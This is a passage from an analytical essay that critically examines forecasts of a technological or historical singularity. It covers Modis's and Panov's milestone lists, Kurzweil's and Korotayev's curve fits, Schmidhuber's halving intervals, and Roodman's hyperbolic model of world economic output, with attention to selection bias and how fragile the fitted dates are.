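| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | not yet known | not yet known |

The rate of change here is calculated from the gaps between milestones, not measured directly. If compilers include less important events as they get closer to their own time, the gaps shrink and the calculated rate rises, even if the world is changing at a constant speed.

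The assumption matters most for recent milestones. By this measure, about three quarters of all change since the Big Bang took place between 1900 and 1995. Modis responds to people who object to mixing galaxies with the Internet by reporting that leaving out the first two milestones, or even everything before humans, would barely alter his fitted curves. It also means that a few recent dates decide the result. For example, adding the personal computer as a milestone in 1975 would change the last gaps from 50 and 45 years to 50, 25 and 20. The pace of change would then appear to be still rising instead of levelling off.

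### The lists that Kurzweil borrowed

*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, criticizes how Kurzweil used this material. Many of the criticisms concern weaknesses that Modis had found in his own lists. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole span with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a complete list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says the other twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

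The remaining lists covered only part of the span, and each specialist concentrated on their own discipline, so a minor step in one field could count as much as a major one in another. Modis writes that Kurzweil neither checked the quality of the data nor estimated the errors. Kurzweil also counted Modis's canonical list, an average of thirteen of the others, as a separate list, which allowed him to claim fifteen independent sources.

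The last charge is the most clear-cut, because an average of thirteen lists adds no information to them and is bound to agree with them. The complaints about quality apply equally to Modis, who drew his own forecasts from the same data. He is fairly open about this, and writes that there are too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

### Why recent events crowd together

A list of milestones can seem to accelerate towards a date even if history itself isn't accelerating. Suppose a historian in the year 2000 picks four events that are 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years old. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. If each later gap is again a tenth of the one before, the next gaps are 9 years, 0.9 years and so on, for a total of 10 years. The pole is therefore in 2000, the year the historian wrote the list. A historian who followed the same rule in 1900 would have found a pole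 in 1900.

People don't choose events by such an exact rule, but they come close because they know and care more about recent times. A pole some decades after the list was written is also compatible with this bias, because compilers hesitate to judge the last few years and so include fewer very recent events than the rule would.

Modis raises the problem himself in an afterthought, playing devil's advocate. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was, and conceded that fading memory would "suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". The prehistoric part of his list is also biased toward human ancestry. It includes the first orangutans and the split between humans and chimpanzees, which matter mainly to someone tracing that ancestry. We would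 have little reason to expect a list of milestones in the ancestry of beetles to speed up over the same millions of years.

Before Kurzweil's book came out, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar objection in *Postscript Re* (Lanier, 2000), asking whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failures of Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. In the other direction, someone could plot American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, gay rights and animal rights, and find moral progress heading for a singularity in about 1969. The events in both examples are real, but the curve depends on which events a person chooses to list.

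In *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) responds to this charge by saying that his trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asks whether Lanier really imagines a calculating device from 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001.

That is a good answer for computing. Anyone can look up what an old machine cost and how fast it ran without deciding whether it was a turning point in history. The answer doesn't apply to the milestone graphs, for which Kurzweil relied on agreement among his fifteen lists.

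Using many lists reduces errors that differ between compilers, such as a geologist's preference for geological events, but not errors that all the compilers share. They all looked back from roughly the same present, so a bias towards recent events would push every list in the same direction. A better test would compare lists from different centuries to see whether the pole moves forward with the date of the list, but Kurzweil and Modis had only modern lists.

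### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found the same kind of pattern, with a pole in about 2040, in his paper *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007). He measures history in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to leave Africa 512 lifetimes before the pole, people invent the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before it, and agriculture follows at 128. He keeps halving the interval until he reaches the end of the Cold War and the rise of the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before the pole. He says the real dates fit if each interval has an error bar of not much more than 10%.

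With errors of that size, the older entries barely constrain the year. Printing in China appears 16 lifetimes, or 1,280 years, before the pole. A 10% error is 128 years, so this entry fits any pole from 1912 to 2168. Only the last few entries can narrow the range, and they are very broad. The 1960 entry, for instance, covers post-war society and pop culture, nuclear deterrence, the population explosion, spacecraft, commercial computers and the structure of DNA. A reader who preferred 2030 or 2050 could probably find suitable events in each recent period.

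Schmidhuber tells his readers to treat his list with caution. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the event, and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040, so he has a motive to notice patterns that fit. He also suggests a general rule that people and their history books may give equal memory to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. Under this rule, every generation would see important events coming faster and faster as they approached its own time, and he thinks this may be why there have always been prophets announcing the end. His list has one entry for every halving of the time left, which is very nearly what the rule would produce.

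### The dispute over S-curves

The price-performance trend doesn't depend on a choice of historical events, but extending it to 2045 still assumes that the process behind it won't change. Modis thinks growth will slow before then because, in his view, all natural growth is logistic and looks exponential only in its early part.

The early part of a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. When a quantity has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). At 1% of the ceiling the difference is 1%, too small to see in the scatter of almost any data. At 13% it is 15%, and Modis thinks most readers would agree that the two curves can no longer be confused. Data can therefore reveal a ceiling seven times today's level, but are unlikely to reveal one a hundred times today's level. If computing kept doubling every sixteen months, it would grow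 a hundredfold in about nine years.

A forecaster who assumes logistic growth also has to estimate the ceiling, and the estimate can vary widely with the period chosen. Modis got a ceiling of about 9 billion people when he fitted world population over the twentieth century, but 1,750 billion, to be reached by about 2700, when he fitted the years 0 to 2000.

His record with S-curves is mixed. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths in the late 1990s, and AIDS deaths did level off near that share by 1995. But in 2012 he expected Internet users outside America and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% of the population in ten years. In 2024, Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected a majority of the world's population, which would be impossible if only a third of people outside those two regions were online.

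Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves. In his reply on Edge, he divides a century of computing into five such curves: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors. As a technology approaches its limit, he argues, the pressure to find a replacement grows, so the overall trend stays exponential. In 2001 he expected flat chips to reach their limit within ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional chips to replace them.

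Modis answers that such a cascade forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves and Italians built their railways in three, and in both cases the total still levelled off. According to Modis, Kurzweil also accepts a final ceiling but places it after the Singularity, so they disagree about how far away it is.

Lanier doubted that there is always room for a trend to continue. Dinosaurs grew ever larger in a kind of arms race, he wrote, but never became as big as the universe. Kurzweil replied on Edge that extra size may or may not help an animal, whereas better price-performance clearly helps a technology. That gives people a reason to keep looking for the next kind of computer, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be one to find. Modis expects even the demand to fade, with people losing interest in ever faster computers just as nobody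 now asks for thinner pocket calculators. On this point events have favoured Kurzweil, who reports that companies invested $189 billion in AI in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier.

The percentage growth rate of the whole trend is the best evidence for deciding between the two views. If computing follows one large logistic curve, its growth rate should fall permanently as it nears the ceiling, and should have halved by the midpoint. If new technologies keep renewing the trend, the rate may dip when one of them matures but should then recover. In Kurzweil's figures, the doubling time was shorter after 2005 than before, so there was no sign of the overall ceiling by 2023.

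In 2006 Modis argued that the number of transistors on a chip could rise at most about thirtyfold more, and that any growth curve ends at less than a hundred times its "knee", the level at which growth begins to look explosive. Price-performance has since risen 11,200-fold, which counts against his argument. Price-performance differs from transistor count, but that difference supports Kurzweil's argument, because engineers can improve price-performance in other ways when one component reaches its limit.

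Past successions of computing technologies make a further thousandfold gain in price-performance quite believable, but they are much weaker support for 2045 as Kurzweil first defined it. His definition requires price-performance to improve at least another hundred billion times, from at most 10^15 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 to 10^26. The past record can't show that engineers will keep finding replacements through eleven more factors of ten.

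### Five milestones that were due by 2021

Modis compared the same two kinds of curve using his 28 milestones. He fitted an exponential and a logistic to the calculated change and used the results to date the next five milestones.

| Future milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

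This exponential reaches infinity at a finite date because Modis plotted change against milestone number instead of calendar year. In this fit, each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into about 26 years after 1995. Modis calculated that by 2022 there would be a new milestone every six days, and infinite change less than a year later. He added that the uncertainty could easily be more than twenty years.

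When Modis made the fits, he had little reason from the data to prefer the logistic. Both curves matched the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the most recent value. Its formula implies a last gap of about 29 years, but the actual gap was 45. On that basis, the logistic has its midpoint around 1990, almost exactly where the list ends. In 2006 he tried another method, which put the midpoint several milestones later and the next milestone in 2008. He then described the two estimates as in good agreement.

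His reading of the gaps is also hard to reconcile with his theory of cascades, in which the individual steps last longest in the middle of the large S-curve and become shorter near the end. He imagines a dock worker who notices that computer models are changing three times as often as before and concludes that the technology is about 87% exhausted. If each milestone begins a new step, the shrinking gaps in his list would mean that history is close to its ceiling. But in the milestone fit, he takes the shortest gaps as a sign that history is only halfway to that ceiling.

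Twenty years later, Modis argued that events had settled the matter. He wrote that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared, and that nothing in the past 25 years compared with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He is right that the exponential has failed. By now it implies a turning point in world history every week, and even a generous count won't find that many.

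The logistic has passed only an easy test so far, because it predicts no new milestone until 2033. Whether one has already occurred is also a matter of judgement, which here is left to the forecaster. Modis counted modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes as one milestone, and he suggests that achievements in AI, robotics and nanotechnology might together make up the one in 2033. Someone else could just as well combine smartphones, gene editing and large language models into a milestone around 2020. Boyer's list included two future events, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans, and Modis remarks that some scientists might prefer these as the milestones for 2033 and 2078.

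A single milestone around 2020 would come far too late for the exponential, which predicted five by then, and more than ten years too early for the logistic. A slower acceleration would still be possible, such as the hyperbola that Andrey Korotayev fitted to the same series, which does not reach its pole until 2029.

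## Panov, Korotayev and the dates 2027 and 2029

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of turning points, separate from Modis's, and a hyperbola fitted to it has its pole in 2027. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, published this fit together with the one that gives 2029, and was astonished by how similar they were. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because hyperbolas with poles decades apart fit the same lists almost equally well. Korotayev thinks the pole indicates that a very long acceleration is coming to an end, and he doesn't expect anything to become infinite.

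### Panov's twenty revolutions

Panov presented his results in Moscow in 2003. His list of twenty "biospheric revolutions" starts with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ends in 1991 with the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalization of information. Several early entries are crises, such as the one 1.5 billion years ago when oxygen from bacteria poisoned many older microbes. Later ones include the first stone tools, farming, cities, and steam power.

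Panov estimated that each phase between revolutions was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Phases that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, so he could calculate when the sequence would end. According to Korotayev, Panov's answer was 2004, the year after the Moscow talk. Panov named this point after the historian Igor Diakonov, whose book *The Paths of History* was among his sources, and soon began to study the slowdown of science and technology.

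### From gaps to a curve

Korotayev fitted his curves to the rate at which events occur, which is 1 divided by the number of years until the next event. Modis had used the same calculation to measure change. The 45 years from DNA and the transistor in 1950 to the Internet in 1995 give a rate of about 0.022 events a year, which Korotayev assigned to 1950, the start of the gap. The last event on a list has no rate because no event follows it. Korotayev left out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil did, which leaves 27 events and 26 rates from Modis's list.

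Korotayev then looked for the pole that gave the best fit for each list. With t as the calendar year, he found

Modis's list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

Korotayev dropped the fitted exponents on the denominators because they were 1.003 and 1.01, close enough to 1. The first curve has its pole at 2029. On that curve, turning points came about once a century around 1829 and about once every thousand years around 29 CE.

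Korotayev judges the hyperbolic fits by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. It was 0.9989 for Modis's list and 0.9991 for Panov's. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reports an R² of only 0.2755 for an exponential fitted to Modis's list. He is right that the events on the list don't speed up exponentially. But the compilers' bias towards recent events would also produce a hyperbola, so the shape of the curve doesn't establish that history itself accelerated in this way.

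### What an R² of 0.9989 leaves open

The rates on Modis's list range from one event in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million. Because this range is so wide, even large errors hardly affect R². The curve is typically off by about 21% on the gap between events. After the first mammals, for example, it gives a gap of 102 million years, while the list has 71 million.

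A hyperbola would closely fit almost any list of events that covers such a span. If each event's age were chosen at random between a fifth and four fifths of the age of the one before it, about two dozen events would cover the same range, and a hyperbola would typically fit them with an R² of about 0.995.

R² is even less useful for finding the year. The table compares the gaps that follow some of the milestones on Modis's list with the gaps on Korotayev's curve, with its pole either in 2029 or moved by twenty years.

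| Milestone | Actual gap (years) | Pole in 2009 | Pole in 2029 | Pole in 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 570 million | 487 million | 487 million | 487 million |
| Modern humans | 69,900 | 51,465 | 51,475 | 51,484 |
| Agriculture | 6,093 | 5,360 | 5,370 | 5,379 |
| Renaissance | 314 | 267 | 277 | 286 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 114 | 124 | 133 |
| Modern physics, cars | 50 | 53 | 63 | 73 |
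| DNA, transistor | 45 | 29 | 38 | 48 |

Moving the pole by twenty years changes every gap on the curve by about ten years, which is a large change for the last two or three milestones but trivial for the rest. The last two milestones also fit different dates. The gap after modern physics best fits a pole in 2009, while the gap after DNA and the transistor best fits one in 2049.

Repeating the regression on Modis's 26 rates, with the pole fixed in advance and the other constants free to adjust, gives these results.

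| Pole fixed at | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.9988 | 22% |
| 2029 | 0.9989 | 21% |
| 2049 | 0.9988 | 21% |
| 2100 | 0.9984 | 25% |

A standard significance test would reject a pole at 2100 but not one at 2009 or 2049. So if the hyperbola is the right curve, the list gives some information about the date, but not enough to distinguish between poles forty years apart. Panov's list doesn't fix the date any more precisely, since moving its pole from 2027 back to his own date of 2004 lowers R² by only about 0.0002.

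Other methods produce other dates. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists and got 2058 for Modis's, give or take 18 years, and 2016 for Panov's, give or take 3. They fitted a straight line to the gaps themselves and forced it through the last gap. The time from the start of the last gap to the pole is then the length of that gap divided by the slope. For Modis's list the slope is 0.513, so each year added to the last gap moves the pole about two years later.

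The 2058 date also rests on a mistake. Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, but Modis counted from 2000. Their version therefore puts the sequencing of the human genome in 2015 and makes all the other events twenty years too recent. Correcting this moves their pole to 2038, and their margin then includes Korotayev's 2029.

They dated Panov's events correctly, yet analyses of his list have now put the pole at 2004, 2016 and 2027. The three-year margin around 2016 excludes the other two dates because it covers only the scatter of the points around one line and not the choice of method, which matters more here. Bellina and colleagues themselves warn that the year depends strongly on where the list ends, and call a reliable estimate "almost impossible".

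### How independent are the two lists?

Korotayev had "serious doubts" when he first saw these lists, and he still has many complaints about their descriptions and dates. He changed his mind because Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, had arrived at nearly the same curve without knowing of each other's work. Korotayev compared their references and found no source in common. Modis had used only works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were in Russian.

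He also shows that the lists differ a good deal between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis lists ten events and Panov seven. But those events have almost no influence on the pole. The recent events determine it, and these are very similar in the two lists.

| Modis | Years before 2000 | Panov | Years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | 10,500 |
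| Writing, large civilizations | 4,907 | Urban revolution | 5,500 |
| Greek city states, Buddha | 2,437 | Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 2,650 |
| Fall of Rome, rise of Islam | 1,440 | Start of the Middle Ages | 1,485 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | Start of the modern period, printing | 500 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | Steam and electricity | 165 |
| Modern physics, cars | 100 | no entry | |
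| DNA, transistor | 50 | Information revolution | 50 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | Information globalization | 9 |

(Modis printed 19,200 years for agriculture in one version of his list, which Korotayev takes to be a misprint. For Panov, the table uses the middle of each range of dates, as Korotayev did.)

Each of Panov's revolutions since the start of farming has a counterpart on Modis's list. Historians in Geneva and Moscow divide the past into much the same periods, so Panov and Modis could arrive at the same divisions even if they used none of the same books. Panov's earlier entries follow textbook divisions too, including the start of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras. The two men made their lists within about a year of each other, so they share any bias towards recent events.

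Korotayev mentions one much earlier attempt, by the American historian Henry Adams in 1909, which gave 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. The bias would produce a date like 1921, only twelve years after Adams was writing, but not one like 2025, 116 years after, so his two answers don't settle the question.

Panov's pole also falls in the same year as von Foerster's, if von Foerster's date is rounded to 2027. Korotayev attaches little importance to this match, which he says involves "a very high degree of coincidence".

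### The pole as a turning point

Some writers on Big History, a field that studies the cosmos, life and humanity as a single history, expect a great transition at the pole. Akop Nazaretyan places it around the middle of this century. Korotayev thinks the pole shows that the acceleration must give way to something else, and that development has probably already begun to slow.

Korotayev's best evidence is world population, which stopped following its own hyperbolic curve decades before the date at which that curve goes to infinity. He puts the turning point at 1973 and argues that technological and economic development reached theirs at about the same time.

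He also has a reason to expect the two to stop accelerating together. If more people have more ideas, a larger population should produce the next revolution sooner. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev uses, found that the human population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next, and that the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The rate of revolutions would then be proportional to the number of people, so it would stop accelerating when population did.

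This is a reasonable argument for the human part of the record, though Fomin's match adds little to it. Two hyperbolas with nearly the same pole always rise by about the same factor over the same period, whether or not one causes the other. The mechanism also can't explain why the same curve fits the first 4 billion years or so of the list, when there were no human inventors.

The milestones provide hardly any evidence of a slowdown. Only one gap between milestones on each list includes 1973. That gap lasted 45 years on Modis's list, compared with 38 on the curve, and 41 years on Panov's, about the same as on the curve. The case for a turn in 1973 therefore rests on population, economic growth and studies of innovation.

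Korotayev's reading also makes the date much less informative. Any real process must stop following a hyperbola before its pole, so a turn in 1973, 2000 or 2025 would be equally consistent with a pole in 2029.

The claim that development is slowing can still be tested. If Korotayev's curve had continued after 1995, further milestones would have followed in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. If the pace is falling, the gap after 1995 should be longer than the 45 years before it, so there should be no new milestone until after 2040. In 2050, someone could ask historians who haven't heard of the hypothesis to list the great turning points. Their bias towards recent events would tend to fill the gap, so a long gap would be strong evidence for Korotayev, and a short one only weak evidence against him. If world output per person started growing faster than it did around 1973 and kept doing so, that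 would be better evidence against him, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events.

### A model with no limiting factor

Bellina and colleagues tried to explain the hyperbola instead of only fitting it. They used the theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Each new element roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. They assumed that larger combinations succeed less often, which makes the rate of new milestones proportional to (1 + α)^M, where M is the number of existing elements and α is between 0 and 1. For Modis's list they estimated α at 0.67, so each new milestone raises the rate by about 67%. In continuous time, this gives the same kind of hyperbola that Korotayev found.

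This model includes nothing that could slow the process down, such as a shortage of resources or a point at which useful combinations run out. Bellina and colleagues therefore argue that the pole is practically unrelated to any slowdown, because a slowdown would have to come from limits the model omits. This is a fair objection to treating the pole as a forecast of an inflection. Korotayev can answer that his evidence for the inflection comes from elsewhere, but then the pole adds very little to that evidence.

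Their own treatment of population illustrates the problem. They fitted a hyperbola to the years 1000 to 2020 and got a pole in 2084, with a margin of about seven months. From this fit they calculated that the population should now grow by about 120 million a year. The actual increase from 2020 to 2023 averaged about 75 million a year. They describe the two figures as aligned, but the calculated increase is 60% too high, which is expected because the model leaves out the fall in birth rates.

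They also say earlier work wrongly treated milestones and population as products of the same process. In their model, population grows through interactions between pairs of people, which gives the growth equation with b = 1, and the number of people follows a hyperbola. For milestones, combinations of every size contribute, and the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola, so their number rises much more slowly, as a logarithm. Between 1950 and one year before a pole in 2027, the population formula multiplies the number of people by 77, while Panov's curve adds only about eight revolutions.

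Korotayev had set out this difference in an appendix. He compares the number of people with the rate of milestones, not with their total. The two sides still disagree about whether one process drives both. The fits can't settle the question, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

### Whether discrete steps remove the pole

Bellina and colleagues' more basic objection is that real milestones come one at a time. A model that moves forward in fixed steps of, say, a year reaches any date in finitely many steps. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. The pole appears only when the steps become infinitely short, as they do in a continuous equation.

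To show this, they forecast Modis's next two milestones step by step and got 2045 and 2065. The second is later than their pole of 2058, and they conclude that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete model. (With Modis's events dated correctly, all these years move twenty years earlier.)

But this forecast doesn't use fixed steps. Each step lasts until the next milestone, so the steps get shorter as the rate rises. The gaps are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about a third shorter than the one before. If the calculation continues, these and all later gaps add up to 133 years. Counting from 1970, where they start, infinitely many milestones would occur by 2103. Their procedure postpones the pole by 45 years but doesn't remove it.

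*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the exact condition for a pole, which is that infinitely many turns of a feedback loop take a finite total time. If the time per turn approaches zero too slowly, the total is still infinite. The table starts with a gap of 45 years and compares three ways of shortening the later ones. In the second column, each gap is about a third shorter than the one before, as in the forecast by Bellina and colleagues. In the third, the gaps are 45 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last column follows the second, but with no gap shorter than ten years.

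| Number of gaps | Each a third shorter (total years) | 45 ÷ gap number (total years) | Never below ten years (total years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | 103 | 117 |
| 10 | 131 | 132 | 167 |
| 100 | 133 | 233 | 1,067 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 337 | 10,067 |

Only the second column has a pole. The third is ahead of it after five gaps, and its gaps also shrink towards zero, but its total grows without limit. Someone who had seen only the first few gaps could easily pick the wrong column. How much each turn of the loop adds matters far less than how quickly the turns shorten. Even a fixed gain per turn is enough for a pole if the turns shorten quickly enough.

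Turning points in world history probably have a minimum length, since people need time to adopt a new technology and build institutions around it. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, the gaps between turning points fall below 25 years, about one human generation, in 1978. They fall below ten years in 2008 and below one year in 2027. If a turning point takes a generation to spread, the curve would have had to fail at about the time he thinks development began to slow. That gives him a possible limit that the combinatorial model lacks, although nobody has measured it. But a minimum gap alone would produce a steady pace of one turning point per generation, so the long-term decline he expects would need another cause.

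## World economic output: one accelerating curve or several periods

Records of economic output avoid one weakness of milestone lists, because nobody has to decide which events count as turning points. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates that the world's annual output, or gross world product, rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. At the average growth rate of the first ten thousand years, that increase would have taken about 28,000 years instead of 12,000, so growth has clearly sped up.

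Economists disagree about how world economic growth sped up. Some think the growth rate has always tended to rise with the size of the economy. Output then follows a hyperbola, which in Roodman's version reaches infinity in about 2047. Others think the growth rate jumped once or twice, with farming and with the Industrial Revolution, and had no lasting upward trend in between. In that case, forecasters have no curve to extend to a singularity date and can only guess when the next jump might come.

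### From people to ideas and back to people

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the best-known explanation for continuous acceleration. Before industrialization, most people lived close to subsistence, so extra output supported a larger population and made hardly anyone richer. More people had more ideas, which raised output and let the population grow further. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Using the figures up to 1960, he estimated the feedback exponent at 1.22, so the growth rate more than doubles each time the population doubles.

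Ideas matter so much in this loop because any number of people can use the same one. Roodman illustrates the effect in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an article for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His imaginary economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input grows from two units to six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

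Most textbook models don't behave like this. In the model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate, however large or rich the economy is, and growth settles to a steady pace. Roodman points out that growth is steady only because the modeller assumed it. If people can invest output in every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. This can happen even if each discovery makes the next one harder. In his example, that effect would have to be about three times as strong as estimated from American data for 1930–2015 for constant output to be stable.

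A hyperbola has a reasonable basis in economic theory, but the singularity date has to come from the historical figures.

### Ten thousand simulated histories

Roodman starts from the same growth equation as von Foerster, then adds a constant rate of depreciation and a random shock at every moment. The shocks have lasting effects because growth depends on the economy's size. A plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its growth rate, and a lucky early invention brings later ones forward.

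He fitted this model to gross world product since 10,000 BCE and got a feedback exponent of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%. He then ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE ten thousand times. Among the twenty simulated histories that he plots for Open Philanthropy, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion comes in 1527.

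When Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year for an explosion is 2047. The modeled chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, though Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

He gives a 95% range of 16 years on either side of 2047. That range is the uncertainty in the median date, not the spread of possible explosion dates. Under his formula with the best-fitting constants, 95% of simulated futures explode between about 2038 and 2062. Like von Foerster's margin, both ranges depend on the equation continuing to hold. The 1 in 10^69 figure does too, so it can't be a sensible estimate of the chance that the real economy will avoid an explosion.

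### The missing 7% growth

The growth rate is one of the two numbers that set the time left to a pole. Roodman's model calculates it from the size of the economy alone, not from recent growth. For the economy's size in 2019, his constants imply growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%.

The next table applies his constants to his output figures. The last column shows where the curve's pole would be if the curve started from the output at the beginning of each period and had no random shocks.

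| Period | Growth on the curve at the start | Actual average growth | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 2058 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 2044 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2034 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2032 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2034 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 2037 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 2040 |

Starting from 2019, the curve reaches its pole, the point where output becomes infinite, in 2044. With random shocks included, the median date is 2047. The pole moved earlier until about 1980, while the economy grew faster than the curve predicted, and has moved later since then because growth has fallen short. The 1960 population formula had a similar history. Population initially ran ahead of the formula, and that lead hid the later slowdown for years.

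Roodman's own results also show the date receding. With data up to 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years away.

A forecaster who kept the exponent of 0.55 but used the actual growth rate of the 2010s would get a singularity date around 2070, about fifty years away. Even that date requires the growth rate to start rising again soon, which it hasn't done for half a century.

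Roodman also checked how surprising each observation would have been to someone who had fitted the model only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be scattered evenly, without runs of high or low values. He concludes that nineteenth-century economic growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

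Ordinary random shocks can't easily explain the Industrial Revolution or the recent slowdown. Both bear directly on when growth might take off again, so this is a more serious problem for a singularity date than for the general idea of acceleration.

### From 2022 to 2175

The year 2047 comes from the version of the data that Roodman says he "mildly" prefers. He reports several others.

| Data | Feedback exponent | Median explosion |
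|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

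Population has almost the same exponent as output, but its median explosion date is 128 years later, so the choice of quantity matters a great deal. In Kremer's loop, population and output accelerate together, so a forecaster who believed in the loop could have chosen either. Roodman prefers output because he thinks it better indicates the capacity to innovate, which is a fair reason.

Using annual rather than ten-yearly figures moves the date by 26 years. Roodman reasonably worries that annual figures pick up recessions and recoveries, which could make growth look less responsive to size than it is over longer periods. But he also says that the spacing of the observations needs no adjustment if the model is correct, so the 26-year difference is a reason to doubt the model. The versions with annual data fail both of his tests of fit. The preferred version passes one, though he says this may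 be only because it has so few observations (35).

De Long's alternative reconstruction of output also goes back a million years. The median explosion year in simulations based on it has already passed. This doesn't rule out the forecast, since half of the simulated futures explode later, but someone who trusted the series in 2000 would have expected far faster growth by now than has occurred.

### How to estimate the output of 5000 BCE

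No one recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman multiplies an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he takes a population of 4 million from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and assumes an income of $400 each, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. Maddison also estimated incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Between such dates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population.

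His early output series is therefore mostly a population series expressed in dollars. The method also makes average income in his table fall from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because the Black Death reduced the population. But historians think that European incomes rose after the plague, when fewer people shared the same land.

De Long estimated early incomes from the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman doubts that this relationship held in ancient times. Income rises between the years 1 and 1000 in De Long's estimates but falls slightly in Maddison's later ones.

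The population figures are also shaky. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical, but insisted, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Available estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is not very reassuring because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures.

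In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found "very little empirical support" for a long hyperbolic trend. He is confident that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older pattern.

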